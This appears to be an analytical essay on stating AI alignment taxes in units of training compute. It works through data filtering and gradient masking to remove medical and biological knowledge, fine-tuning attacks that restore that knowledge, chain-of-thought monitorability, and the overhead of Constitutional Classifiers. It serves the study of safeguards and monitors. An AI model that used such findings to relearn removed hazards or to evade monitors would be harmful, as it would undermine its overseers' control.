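Amin (2026) claims in *Lying Is Just a Phase* that carefully curated training data gives "an order-of-magnitude effective scale advantage for alignment", which sounds much like a multiplier. The evidence is that Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained on curated and synthetic text, perform as well at 1 billion parameters as models trained on web text do at 10 billion.

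They match a ratio called coupling. Amin takes two neighbouring sizes in a model family and divides the change in TruthfulQA score by the change in score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. The ratio is positive when truthfulness and reasoning improve together, and negative when one rises while the other falls.

Coupling doesn't measure how truthful a model is. Suppose one family improves from 20% to 25% on TruthfulQA and from 40% to 50% on HellaSwag, while another improves from 50% to 51% and from 70% to 72%. Both gain half a point on TruthfulQA for each point on HellaSwag, a coupling of 0.5, but the second family scores at least twice as high on TruthfulQA. Equal coupling therefore can't show how much compute is equivalent to any given level of truthfulness.

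Curation also seems unlikely to explain the tenfold difference. Across the families with standard training, the size at which coupling turned positive ranged from 0.12 billion parameters for Meta's OPT to 7 billion for Falcon, a factor of about 60 without special curation. Amin also compares two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Coupling at about 1.5 billion parameters rose from 0.025 to 0.830 between them, but Amin notes that other parts of the training recipe changed too. Even if curation did give a tenfold advantage in parameters, that could mean 10 or 100 times the compute, depending on how much text each model was trained on.

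The paper's data are more useful for showing how a baseline can fail. In most of the 16 families, truthfulness fell as small models grew and rose only at larger sizes. Between the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the first OLMo, the HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points while the TruthfulQA score stayed at 31.1%. A technique that made the smaller model more truthful would have no compute equivalent within that range. Testing the claim about curation would require training one architecture on curated text and on web text, at sizes above and below the size where truthfulness starts to rise, and comparing the truthfulness scores themselves.

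## Worked case: removing dangerous knowledge during pretraining

Rathi and Radford, as well as Shilov and colleagues, trained ordinary models at several sizes, so they could convert their results on medicine and biology into compute. Their appendices describe the calculations in enough detail for a reader to check the main figures.

### Filtering medicine out of the training text

Rathi and Radford tested whether a developer can stop a model from learning a dangerous subject by deleting that subject from its training text. They used medicine as a stand-in for weapons because small models know too little about weapons for a test to detect a difference, while existing exams can measure medical knowledge in fairly small models. Medicine is also closely related to biology, which a developer would want to keep. Their definition of medicine, the forget domain, covers symptoms, treatments, human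 physiology and virology, but not public health or psychology. Everything else belongs to the retain domain.

The researchers compared two kinds of filter. Document filtering deletes every page that a classifier considers medical. Token filtering applies only to the medical words and phrases and keeps the rest of the page. In the milder version, loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the stronger version, removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never reads it.

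Medical content is spread thinly across documents, which favors filtering tokens over whole documents. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Filtering whole documents therefore removes about as much harmless text as medical text, and it leaves medical passages in the documents it keeps.

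Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling pages. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They found 600 medical features in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it weakly activated one and was next to a medical token. The second rule catches whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter". Running a model of that size over all the training text would have taken too much compute, so they used these labels to train a smaller classifier built from two models of 224 million parameters each.

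By the usual formulas, training this classifier took about 12% as much compute as pretraining their largest model, and applying it to that model's training text took about another 8%. These are this report's estimates, based on the published sizes and an assumed 20 tokens per parameter for the largest model. Including this compute would barely change a slowdown factor in the thousands. It would also matter less for a bigger model, since the classifier can stay the same size.

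### Where the 7,000-fold figure comes from

The main experiments used models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, token filtering slowed the learning of medicine more than 7,000-fold, and document filtering about 30-fold.

Appendix B.1 of the paper explains the calculation. It is the usual inversion of a baseline curve, here for loss on medical text, except that Rathi and Radford don't fit one curve to all the ordinary models. They plot loss against compute on logarithmic axes and join neighbouring points with straight lines. If two neighbouring ordinary models have compute C₁ and C₂ and losses L₁ and L₂, and the filtered model's loss L_f falls between them, the equivalent compute C_b is given by

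log C_b = log C₁ + (log C₂ − log C₁) × (log L₁ − log L_f)/(log L₁ − log L₂)

The appendix then defines the slowdown as C_b/C_f, where C_f is the compute spent on the filtered model. This ratio is the compute multiplier M, which is about 1/7,000 here. The headline figure is its inverse, so applying the appendix's definition to it would wrongly imply that filtering made training 7,000 times more compute-efficient for medicine.

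The next check is whether the equivalent compute falls within the range used to train the ordinary models. If each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, and the largest model would have taken about 4.0 × 10^20 FLOP, only about 890 times as much as the smallest. The last three rows of the table depend on that assumption and don't appear in the paper.

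| | Document filtering | Token filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown on medicine | About 30-fold | Over 7,000-fold |
| Equivalent compute | 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP | 5.7 × 10^16 FLOP |
| Equivalent ordinary model | 330 million parameters | 22 million parameters |
| Position relative to the 61-million to 1.8-billion range | Inside | Below the smallest model, by a factor of about 8 in compute |

The 30-fold figure is therefore an interpolation between measured models. The 7,000-fold figure requires either a smaller ordinary model or an extrapolation, and it is not entirely clear from the paper which was used. Appendix B.1 describes interpolation, and the list of architectures includes a model with 13 million parameters, which would be small enough. The abstract also mentions models "spanning two orders of magnitude", which fits a range of 13 million to 1.8 billion parameters (a factor of 140) better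 than one starting at 61 million (a factor of 30). However, Rathi and Radford describe using a 13-million-parameter model as a deliberately weak classifier, which could explain why it is on the list.

Neither possibility is ideal. The 13-million-parameter model has only two layers, and nearly all its parameters store its vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so it may not lie on the same curve as the larger models. If the value is instead an extrapolation, it is a short one. If the true slope below 61 million parameters differed by 10% from the slope Rathi and Radford assumed, the slowdown would still be in the thousands, between about 5,800 and 8,800.

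### What a high medical loss can hide

The loss itself is a bigger source of doubt. A model that is never trained to predict medical words learns to give them tiny probabilities, so its loss is very high when they do appear. Some of the extra loss may therefore come from these low probabilities, which are a shallower deficit than a lack of medical knowledge.

Shilov and colleagues correct for this problem after training by fitting one adjustable number for each token in the vocabulary, which can raise the probability of words that the model has wrongly ruled out. Appendix B.1 converts uncorrected losses, so a similar correction would probably lower the 7,000-fold figure, though it is hard to guess by how much.

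Rathi and Radford's comparison with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of an unwanted subject, shows how misleading loss can be. RMU was the easiest technique in the paper to undo, and a short period of further training on medical text restored most of the model's lost performance. But converting its loss to compute would make it appear to be by far the best. After RMU, the model's loss on medical papers was 10.73, about three times the loss after token removal and close to the 11.5 that a model would get by guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens.

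### Exam scores and written answers

Rathi and Radford also tested their models on two sets of multiple-choice medical questions, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, and the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no effect on scores in subjects further from medicine.

These results agree in direction with the loss results, but the scores are too close to chance to confirm a factor of 7,000. An ordinary model trained with a thirtieth of the compute might also score near chance, and then a 30-fold slowdown would look the same on the exam as a 7,000-fold one. Token filtering did still produce lower scores than document filtering on MedQA-USMLE and the medical part of MMLU.

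Written answers show more clearly what the models lacked. The team trained the models to chat, asked them common health questions, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Compared with the ordinary model, token filtering reduced correctness by a factor of up to 20, and relevance and coherence by a factor of about three. When asked how adults get botulism, the ordinary model correctly named contaminated food. The model trained with document filtering also named food as the source, but listed the wrong bacteria. One of the models trained with token filtering attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

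That last answer is wrong, but it is grammatical and reads like advice from a health website. An ordinary model of 22 million parameters would probably have trouble producing a sensible paragraph about anything. The compute equivalent describes only the average loss on medical text, which may be the same for both models. It doesn't show that the small model is weak at language in general, while the filtered one writes fluently but lacks medical knowledge.

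The filtered models could still learn how to respond to medical questions. Rathi and Radford trained them to refuse health questions and answer other requests. With token removal, the model refused health questions twice as often as the ordinary model, without a notable rise in other refusals. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think token filtering makes the task easier because the model only has to recognise words it has never been trained on.

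### Masking instead of deleting

When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training also made it about ten times less effective. Classifiers for real hazards can make many errors. The classifier that *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used to filter out text related to biological threats caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, according to Shilov and colleagues.

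Their alternative, selective gradient masking, leaves the unwanted text in the training data but controls which parameters learn from it. In the main experiment they trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology, 3.7% of the text, as the forget domain. In each layer they reserved a small part of the network for biology: one of the 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and 64 of the 4,096 units that then process it. The model trained on each article in one of three ways:

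- On articles labelled as biology, it used all its parameters to make predictions, but the corrections (the gradients) changed only the reserved ones.
- On a random tenth of the other articles, the reserved parameters were off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them.
- On all remaining articles, training went ahead as normal.

At the end, the team set the reserved parameters to zero, which removed most of the biology.

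The method tolerates missing labels because specialisation tends to reinforce itself. Once the reserved parameters start to specialise in biology, the model also relies on them for biology passages in unlabelled articles, so it stores most of what it learns from those passages there. The team measured the corrections and found that unlabelled text from the forget domain mainly changed the reserved parameters.

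### Penalties on three kinds of knowledge

For the baseline, Shilov and colleagues trained four ordinary models, with 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters, at 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted separate power laws to the losses on biology, neighbouring subjects and general knowledge. Each technique therefore has three compute penalties, one for each kind of text.

They compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, while the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The multipliers in brackets are calculated from the published penalties.

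| Test text | Masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% (M = 0.01) | 95–96% (0.04–0.05) | 95–96% (0.04–0.05) |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% (0.62) | 7% (0.93) | 67% (0.33) |
| Culture, geography, history | 5% (0.95) | −10% (1.10) | −15% (1.15) |

On biology, the techniques look almost equal when compared as percentages, but masking gives a slowdown of about 100-fold and the filters 20- to 25-fold. The 100-fold figure is a slight extrapolation, because it corresponds to 1% of the largest ordinary model's compute and the smallest ordinary model used about 1.8%. The figures for the filters lie within the measured range.

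The strict filter causes the largest loss on the neighbouring subjects because it deletes them outright. Masking causes a smaller loss, but 38% is still a lot for a developer who wants the model to be good at chemistry. Even the weak filter loses 7%, presumably because biology articles also cover some medicine and chemistry.

The negative penalties mean that the filtered models did better on general knowledge than the ordinary model. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones trained on more text about culture, geography and history in place of the removed biology. That may not explain the whole gain, because removing 3.7% of the text leaves room for only about 4% more of everything else, and the weak filter's gain was 10%. The difference could be noise, since with a scaling exponent of 0.1, 10% more compute would lower the loss by only about 1%. The filtered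 models might also have had more capacity for general knowledge because they had less biology to learn.

A developer choosing between masking and filtering should compare the two directly. On general knowledge, masking has M = 0.95 and the weak filter has M = 1.10, so switching from the weak filter to masking is equivalent to losing about 14% of training compute (1 − 0.95/1.10). Switching from the strict filter is equivalent to losing about 17%. These losses are much larger than the published 5%, which compares masking with doing nothing.

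The paper gives the general-knowledge penalty as 5% in some places and 6% in others, a difference too small to matter. But one passage misleadingly describes the 6% as the compute used by the masking operations. The figure is calculated from the final loss and doesn't include any extra operations.

Masking can also produce two models from one training run, since the developer can keep a copy from before the deletion for trusted users. With the standard settings, that copy is poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%, because so few parameters were allowed to learn it. Looser settings reduced this penalty to 30% but made the deletion considerably less effective. The public version's slowdown fell from about 100-fold to about 8-fold, which is equivalent to a penalty of 88%.

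### Leaked tokens and the cost of relearning

Shilov and colleagues also express removal in training tokens, by estimating how much the masked model learns from unwanted text that escapes labelling. They add varying amounts of unwanted text to an ordinary model's training data and find the amount that gives the same loss as the masked model. The leakage is this amount divided by the amount of unlabelled unwanted text in the masked model's training data. As with a compute equivalent, they start from a loss and look up the matching amount on a baseline curve, but this curve plots loss against exposure to the unwanted subject instead of compute.

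They measured leakage in small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled. The resulting model had as much knowledge of Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. In their largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. A filter has a leakage of 100% by definition, since the model learns normally from whatever gets through.

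Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on the removed subject. To measure how firmly the knowledge is gone, researchers count how many tokens on that subject it takes to bring the model's loss down to that of an ordinary model. The table shows results from Shilov and colleagues for biology and from *DETER* for medicine. DETER trains the model on filtered text but regularly inserts a step that raises its loss on medical text.

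| Technique | Forget domain and model size | Tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|
| RMU on an ordinary model | Biology, 254 million | 13 million |
| Weak filter | Biology, 254 million | 85 million |
| Strict filter | Biology, 254 million | 92 million |
| Masking | Biology, 254 million | 92 million |
| Document filter | Medicine, 1.03 billion | 0.10 million |
| RMU after a document filter | Medicine, 1.03 billion | 0.15 million |
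| Token filter | Medicine, 1.03 billion | 0.23 million |
| DETER | Medicine, 1.03 billion | 2.09 million |

In Rathi and Radford's experiments at 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. The ratio to RMU was 3 for loss masking and 13 for token removal.

The two halves of the table differ greatly. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens after masking, about two thirds of the biology in the original training data. The larger model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of one book, to undo document filtering. Much of this gap probably comes from differences between the tests. In the biology experiment, the model had already trained on Wikipedia, so it could learn little from more Wikipedia except biology. The medical models had trained on educational web pages, so they learned the style of research writing from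 medical papers as well as medicine, and both lower the loss. For the medical models, the attacker also used whichever training settings worked fastest. Relearning token counts can therefore be compared within a study but rarely between studies.

The number of tokens needed to relearn the removed knowledge also differs less between techniques than the slowdown does. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, token filtering had about 230 times the slowdown of document filtering, but token removal, its more durable version, took about 9 times as many tokens to undo. In the DETER experiments, the ratio was just over 2. The number of relearning tokens is more relevant for an open model, which anyone can retrain. If the developer keeps the weights private and users can only ask questions, the slowdown is a better guide to what they will get.

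### From stand-ins to real hazards

Medicine made up a large share of Rathi and Radford's training text, and biology was 3.7% of Wikipedia. Dangerous material is likely to be much rarer. A slowdown is measured by comparing the filtered model with an unfiltered one trained on the subject, so if the unfiltered model's training text contains little dangerous material, filtering has less knowledge to remove.

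Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language their own removable modules. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the training text. With half of the text unlabelled, their 800-million-parameter model had a "compute ratio" (another name for M) of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Those are slowdowns of 1.7-fold and 1.2-fold, far below 100-fold.

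The missing labels and the method of measurement each account for some of that. Roland and colleagues estimate the equivalent compute from the loss of a single ordinary model at earlier points in its training. Unfinished runs are a weak baseline, so removal looks less effective than it is. Roland and colleagues also suggest that small models improve on specialist text mostly by getting better at language in general, which filtering doesn't remove. In their experiments from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap on virology widened with model size, although they add that the larger models still knew more virology in absolute terms.

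*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of models at Anthropic. On a test of harmful capabilities, the models' margin above random guessing fell by 33%. Converting that drop into a slowdown would require scores on the same test from models of several sizes trained on unfiltered data.

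All of these models are small. Shilov and colleagues warn that frontier models learn so efficiently that a few documents missed by a filter might be enough to teach them the dangerous knowledge. If so, the 95% penalty at 254 million parameters would be too optimistic an estimate for frontier models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists scaling data curation to larger models and datasets as an open problem, and cites one filtering attempt that was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model.

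Loss is also an imprecise measure of danger. A model could have a high average loss because it fails badly on a few words while predicting the rest well. Shilov and colleagues checked for this and found that masking had raised the loss across biology text generally. But their models were too small to produce meaningful results on tests of dangerous abilities, so we don't know how a 100-fold slowdown on biology would affect someone trying to make a weapon. Using loss this way also assumes that the model has to rely on its own knowledge. According to Rathi and Radford, *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering gave little protection when an attacker supplied the missing information in the prompt, and a model with access to a search engine could find some of it unaided.

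## Stating the alignment tax in units of compute

Some alignment taxes, such as the 5% penalty on general knowledge from gradient masking, are already stated in training compute. Most are measured in other units, such as benchmark points, months of delay or the cost of running a second model, and not all of these can be converted precisely to training compute.

### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI at the time, sorts these costs into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

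- A performance tax is a drop in some ability compared with an unaligned model.
- A development tax is the money and effort that go into aligning the model, including researchers' time, human feedback and compute.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one that is aligned enough to release.

Compute is a poor measure of the development tax. Leike roughly guesses that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, but feedback training for the largest InstructGPT model took only 1.6% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. Staff and human labels probably explain much of the difference. Leike adds that most of the development effort doesn't depend on model size, although developers have reason to spend more on aligning a more expensive model.

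Converting a delay to compute requires an assumption about how fast other developers' training compute grows. Leike says the alignment process took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, once the company could reuse its data and code. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the estimate used earlier for notable models, it grows 2.9-fold in nine months and 1.4-fold in three. Leike thinks the delay could lengthen again, because developers will need new methods for models whose work people struggle to evaluate.

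### Restoring performance with more compute

Leike proposes measuring the performance tax as the extra inference compute (the compute used to run a model) needed to restore the lost performance. If the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to match the unaligned one, the tax is T%.

His examples use best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the best. If the aligned model always needs two answers to do as well as the unaligned model does with one, it uses twice the compute, and the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on 10% of tasks and one on the rest, Leike calculates a tax of 4 × 10% = 40%. A reader pointed out that the correct figure is 30%:

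0.10 × 4 + 0.90 × 1 = 1.30

Leike's 40% includes the first answer on the difficult tasks, which the unaligned model would have had to write too. Both examples also leave out the compute needed to pick the best answer. If the aligned model never produces a good answer to some question, sampling more answers won't help, so the tax on that question has no finite value.

The alternative is to state the tax in training compute, using the multiplier M from the baseline curve for the ability that got worse. Restoring the ability by training a larger model with the same technique takes 1/M times the compute, if M stays the same at the larger budget. The larger model also costs more to run. The last column below assumes the Chinchilla rule, under which model size grows with the square root of compute.

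| Multiplier M | Compute penalty | Extra training compute to restore the ability | Extra compute per token afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.77 | 23% | 30% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 900% | 216% |

Leike expresses the alignment tax as the percentage of compute a developer must add, whereas a compute penalty is the percentage of compute already lost. A 30% tax is therefore different from a 30% penalty. The two measures are close when the tax is small, but the difference becomes large as the tax grows.

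Leike's measure is easier to apply because it requires only the aligned model and its unaligned counterpart, not a series of ordinary models. But a developer pays for extra training once and for extra inference every time someone uses the model, so reporting the two costs separately is clearer.

### What readable and monitored models cost

An early attempt to measure a safety-related property in training compute came from interpretability, the study of how models work internally. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder to describe GPT-4's internal activity with 16 million features. They then replaced the activity at one layer, about five sixths of the way through GPT-4, with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. The modified model's loss matched that of a model trained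 with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, so M was 0.1.

On an older measure, the same autoencoder scored 98.2%. That measure compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the layer's activity to zero, which is so great that even a poor reconstruction looks good. The compute equivalent suggests that the features miss much more than this score implies. Developers don't have to accept this loss in performance, however, because they can study the features without making the model run on them.

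In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a later OpenAI team (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) made the model itself easier to understand. They trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights, the parameters connecting one unit to another, to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the team removed as much of the network as possible without losing the ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

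These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second when multiplying dense blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion on other work, and the scattered zeros in a sparse model break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement but think sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones. They hope to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3. If the same ratio applied at that size, training one would take 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to train a large commercial model today.

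Keeping a model's reasoning readable imposes a different kind of alignment tax. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested how well a second model could detect properties such as deception or bias from a model's chain of thought. The researchers trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, applied reinforcement learning to all of them on the same tasks, and compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor.

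OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra inference compute and the slight loss of capability that can come with choosing the smaller model. The announcement gives no single figure for either. In a hypothetical example, a model with a tenth of the parameters that writes 20 times as many tokens uses twice the inference compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, it would have taken only a hundredth of the pretraining compute. A developer that has already trained the large model would not save any pretraining compute by switching to the smaller one. The comparison also leaves out how long users wait for an answer. The researchers trained each model only once.

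The clearest figure for inference overhead comes from Constitutional Classifiers, models that Anthropic trains to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports an overhead of 23.7%, based on the estimated cost per token for a random sample of user queries. The classifiers also raised the share of queries refused by 0.38 percentage points.

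In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced separate checks on questions and answers with one classifier that reads both together, which raised the classifiers' compute by 50%. Screening all conversations first with a classifier that uses less compute lowered the total to 27.8% of the previous generation's. Replacing that screening classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activity the model has already computed, lowered it to 3.5%.

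The probe needs little extra compute because it reuses the main model's computation. The paper estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a final overhead of roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4. Taking 3.5% of the original 23.7% gives a similar figure, 0.8%.

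| Safety property | Training compute | Running compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's activity rebuilt from features (2024) | 90% penalty | Not reported |
| Small, readable circuits (2025) | 100 to 1,000 times as much | 100 to 1,000 times as much |
| Reasoning that is easier to monitor (2025) | Less, if the developer trains only the smaller model | More, with no single figure |
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Main model unchanged | 23.7% more |
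| Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | Main model unchanged | About 1% more |

The classifier figures leave out the one-time compute for training the classifiers and the harm from wrongly refusing requests. The newer system refused 0.05% of queries in a month of testing on real traffic. More compute doesn't help someone whose harmless request is refused, so refusals should be reported separately. The drop from 23.7% to about 1% in roughly a year suggests that an alignment tax can depend as much on engineering as on the safety property itself.

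### Converting a drop in score

Many studies still define the alignment tax as a drop in score. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* provides enough data for a rough conversion to compute. It reports scores for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models at three sizes, with and without extra safety training on 10,000 examples. The paper also tests a variant of this training that removes the part of each training update most likely to damage general abilities.

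The multipliers below do not appear in the paper. They depend on the assumptions that Alibaba trained all three model sizes on the same number of tokens, which makes compute proportional to model size, and that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute between neighbouring models. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam used earlier, IFEval is a test of whether a model follows precise instructions, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

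| | MMLU | IFEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 0.5 billion parameters | 37.1% | 22.6% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary model, 3 billion | 65.4% | 54.7% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary model, 7 billion | 73.5% | 64.3% | 3.3% |
| 7 billion, after safety training | 72.0% | 57.3% | 0.8% |
| Drop in points | 1.5 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Multiplier M | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Compute penalty | 14% | 46% | 91% |
| Compute penalty with the variant | 3% | 11% | None |

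Instruction following lost the most points, but the largest loss in compute was by far on SimpleQA, where the model fell almost to the level of an ordinary model with 0.6 billion parameters. Converting points to compute puts the losses in proportion, since a loss of 2.5 points matters much more on a test where the best score is 3.3%.

The 91% figure can also mislead. An ordinary model with 0.6 billion parameters would get about 41% on MMLU, while the safety-trained model got 72%, so the two are hardly equivalent overall. SimpleQA scores this low are also sensitive to small changes. The model may have become less willing to answer rather than forgotten facts.

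A compute penalty also doesn't show how much compute it would take to repair the damage. The variant avoided most of the loss and took 67 minutes longer to train than the original, which took 109 minutes. It was slightly less safe, scoring 87.4% on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests, compared with 90.5% for the original. A better recipe can therefore recover most of a 46% penalty with very little compute, even though the penalty is equivalent to losing almost half of a pretraining run.

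Averaging over tasks hides even more. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to prefer some answers over others, then tested it on three tasks involving company filings. Over eight training runs, accuracy fell by an average of 0.55 points at extracting details, 3.52 points at writing structured commands and 30 points at sorting requests into five categories. The mean of the three drops is about 11 points, which is not close to any of them. The preferences concerned the style and accuracy of answers rather than safety, so the result is evidence about a common training method, not safety training as such.

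Yuan tested only one model size, so these drops can't be converted to compute. But they show how a scoring error could produce a large compute penalty that isn't real. Partway through training, accuracy at extracting details appeared to be 61.6% under strict matching, but it was 98.8% when the scorer accepted "1" and "Item 1" as the same answer.

Yuan also decided in advance that an ability would count as preserved if the change stayed within 5 points, allowing for uncertainty. This is better than treating a statistically insignificant drop as no drop. But 5 points can still be a lot of compute: for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a 5-point drop on MMLU would be a penalty of about 41%.

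### Whether the tax can be negative

Alignment training sometimes improves general abilities, which makes the tax negative and M greater than 1. The best-known early report of this is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., Anthropic, 2022), which found that human feedback reduced the capabilities of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but improved those of larger ones. Testing only small models would therefore have given the wrong sign for larger ones.

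It is unclear how far that pattern applies to newer training methods. In the Qwen results, the compute penalty on MMLU was 13% at 3 billion parameters and 14% at 7 billion, so it didn't shrink with size. But both models are below the size at which Bai and colleagues saw the change.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* cites their result to argue that researchers should look for techniques that improve both safety and capability. Developers would adopt these for commercial reasons, as leading companies did with human feedback. Leike similarly observes that most customers preferred InstructGPT to ordinary models of the same size. He suspects they would have preferred it even if OpenAI had spent much more inference compute on the ordinary models.

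One reader of the essay argued that the right comparison is with a model trained by the same method to be helpful but not harmless. That model would probably be even more capable, so training for harmlessness would still reduce capabilities. Another pointed out that if a company knows a cheaper way to improve capabilities, money spent on alignment is still a tax. The authors replied that some alignment techniques may themselves be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. A third reader warned that alignment research can make AI more useful on average without making a safe transformative AI easier to build than a dangerous one. The authors agreed and said they value techniques that inherently improve both alignment and capabilities.

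The first objection is about the choice of baseline. Suppose feedback training for helpfulness and harmlessness gives M = 1.10 on general ability relative to a pretrained model, while training for helpfulness alone gives 1.20. The tax is −10% against the pretrained model but about 8% against the helpful-only model (1 − 1.10/1.20). Both figures are correct, but the second is more relevant to competition because few rivals would sell a pretrained model without further training.

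### Setting the gain beside the tax

A technique's safety gain and its tax can be reported as a pair of multipliers, one for the safety outcome and one for general ability. Here are three invented techniques:

| Technique | M for safety | M for general ability | Safety gain divided by tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.95 | 4.75 |
| B | 4 | 0.90 | 3.6 |
| C | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 |

Technique A is better than B on both outcomes, so nobody needs to weigh safety against ability to choose between them. Choosing between A and C does require that. The last column divides the safety multiplier by the tax, where the tax is the factor by which training compute must grow to restore general ability (1/M). It puts C slightly ahead, but only because simple division treats a doubling on safety as fair compensation for a halving on general ability. A more general score makes this assumption visible:

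score = (M for safety)^w × (M for general ability)

The weight w expresses how much safety matters relative to general ability, and dividing one figure by the other sets it to 1. If w is below about 0.93, A is better. The right weight depends on what the model is for and what happens when it fails, so no experiment can determine it.

Restoring the model's original general ability would take 5.3% more training compute with A and 100% more with C. If the multipliers hold at those larger amounts of compute, A would then be as safe as an ordinary model trained with about 5.3 times the original compute, and C as safe as one trained with 20 times. The developer has to decide whether C's additional safety is worth using nearly twice as much training compute as A. It might be for a model that can explain how to make weapons, but probably isn't for one that recommends films.

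Often only the alignment tax can be converted into compute. In the Qwen experiment, safety training raised the largest model's StrongREJECT score from 44.8% to 90.5%. Ordinary models scored 38.4%, 43.1% and 44.8% as they grew. Extending the line through the last two scores implies that an ordinary model would need about four billion times the compute to reach 90.5%. The curve is too flat to make this estimate very meaningful, so it is better to report the rise at equal compute, alongside the separate penalties on MMLU, IFEval and SimpleQA.

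A single combined score can hide a value judgement even when it isn't expressed as compute. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reports an "average gain" of 33.91 for this safety training. The published scores show that this is the mean percentage change across ten benchmarks. One safety test, WildChat, contributes about 30 of those 34 points because its score rose from 16.0% to 64.2%. The score on SimpleQA fell by three quarters, but this subtracts fewer than 8 points. The paper sensibly advises readers to look at the individual benchmarks as well.

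### How large a tax is tolerable

Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper or more capable model. He mentions that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he notes that the products also differed in other ways. The first version of Constitutional Classifiers offers some support for his view, since Cunningham and colleagues write that its overhead of about 23% and its refusals made it less practical to deploy.

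Customers may accept a higher tax than this. Compute is only part of what they pay for, so using 10% more of it need not raise the price by 10%. They also use reasoning models that write many times as many tokens as their predecessors, although these models give better answers. Leike's argument is about markets without common safety standards. If every developer faced the same tax, careful ones would not lose customers to careless ones. OpenAI expects that developers may have to accept a monitorability tax as they deploy more capable models where mistakes matter more.

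Leike thinks a much higher tax, of 10 or even 100 times, could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, since they don't compete for customers. If the research needed for each new generation of AI used compute worth 1% of the cost of developing that generation, a tax of 1,000% would raise the cost of the research to 11%, which a developer could probably afford.

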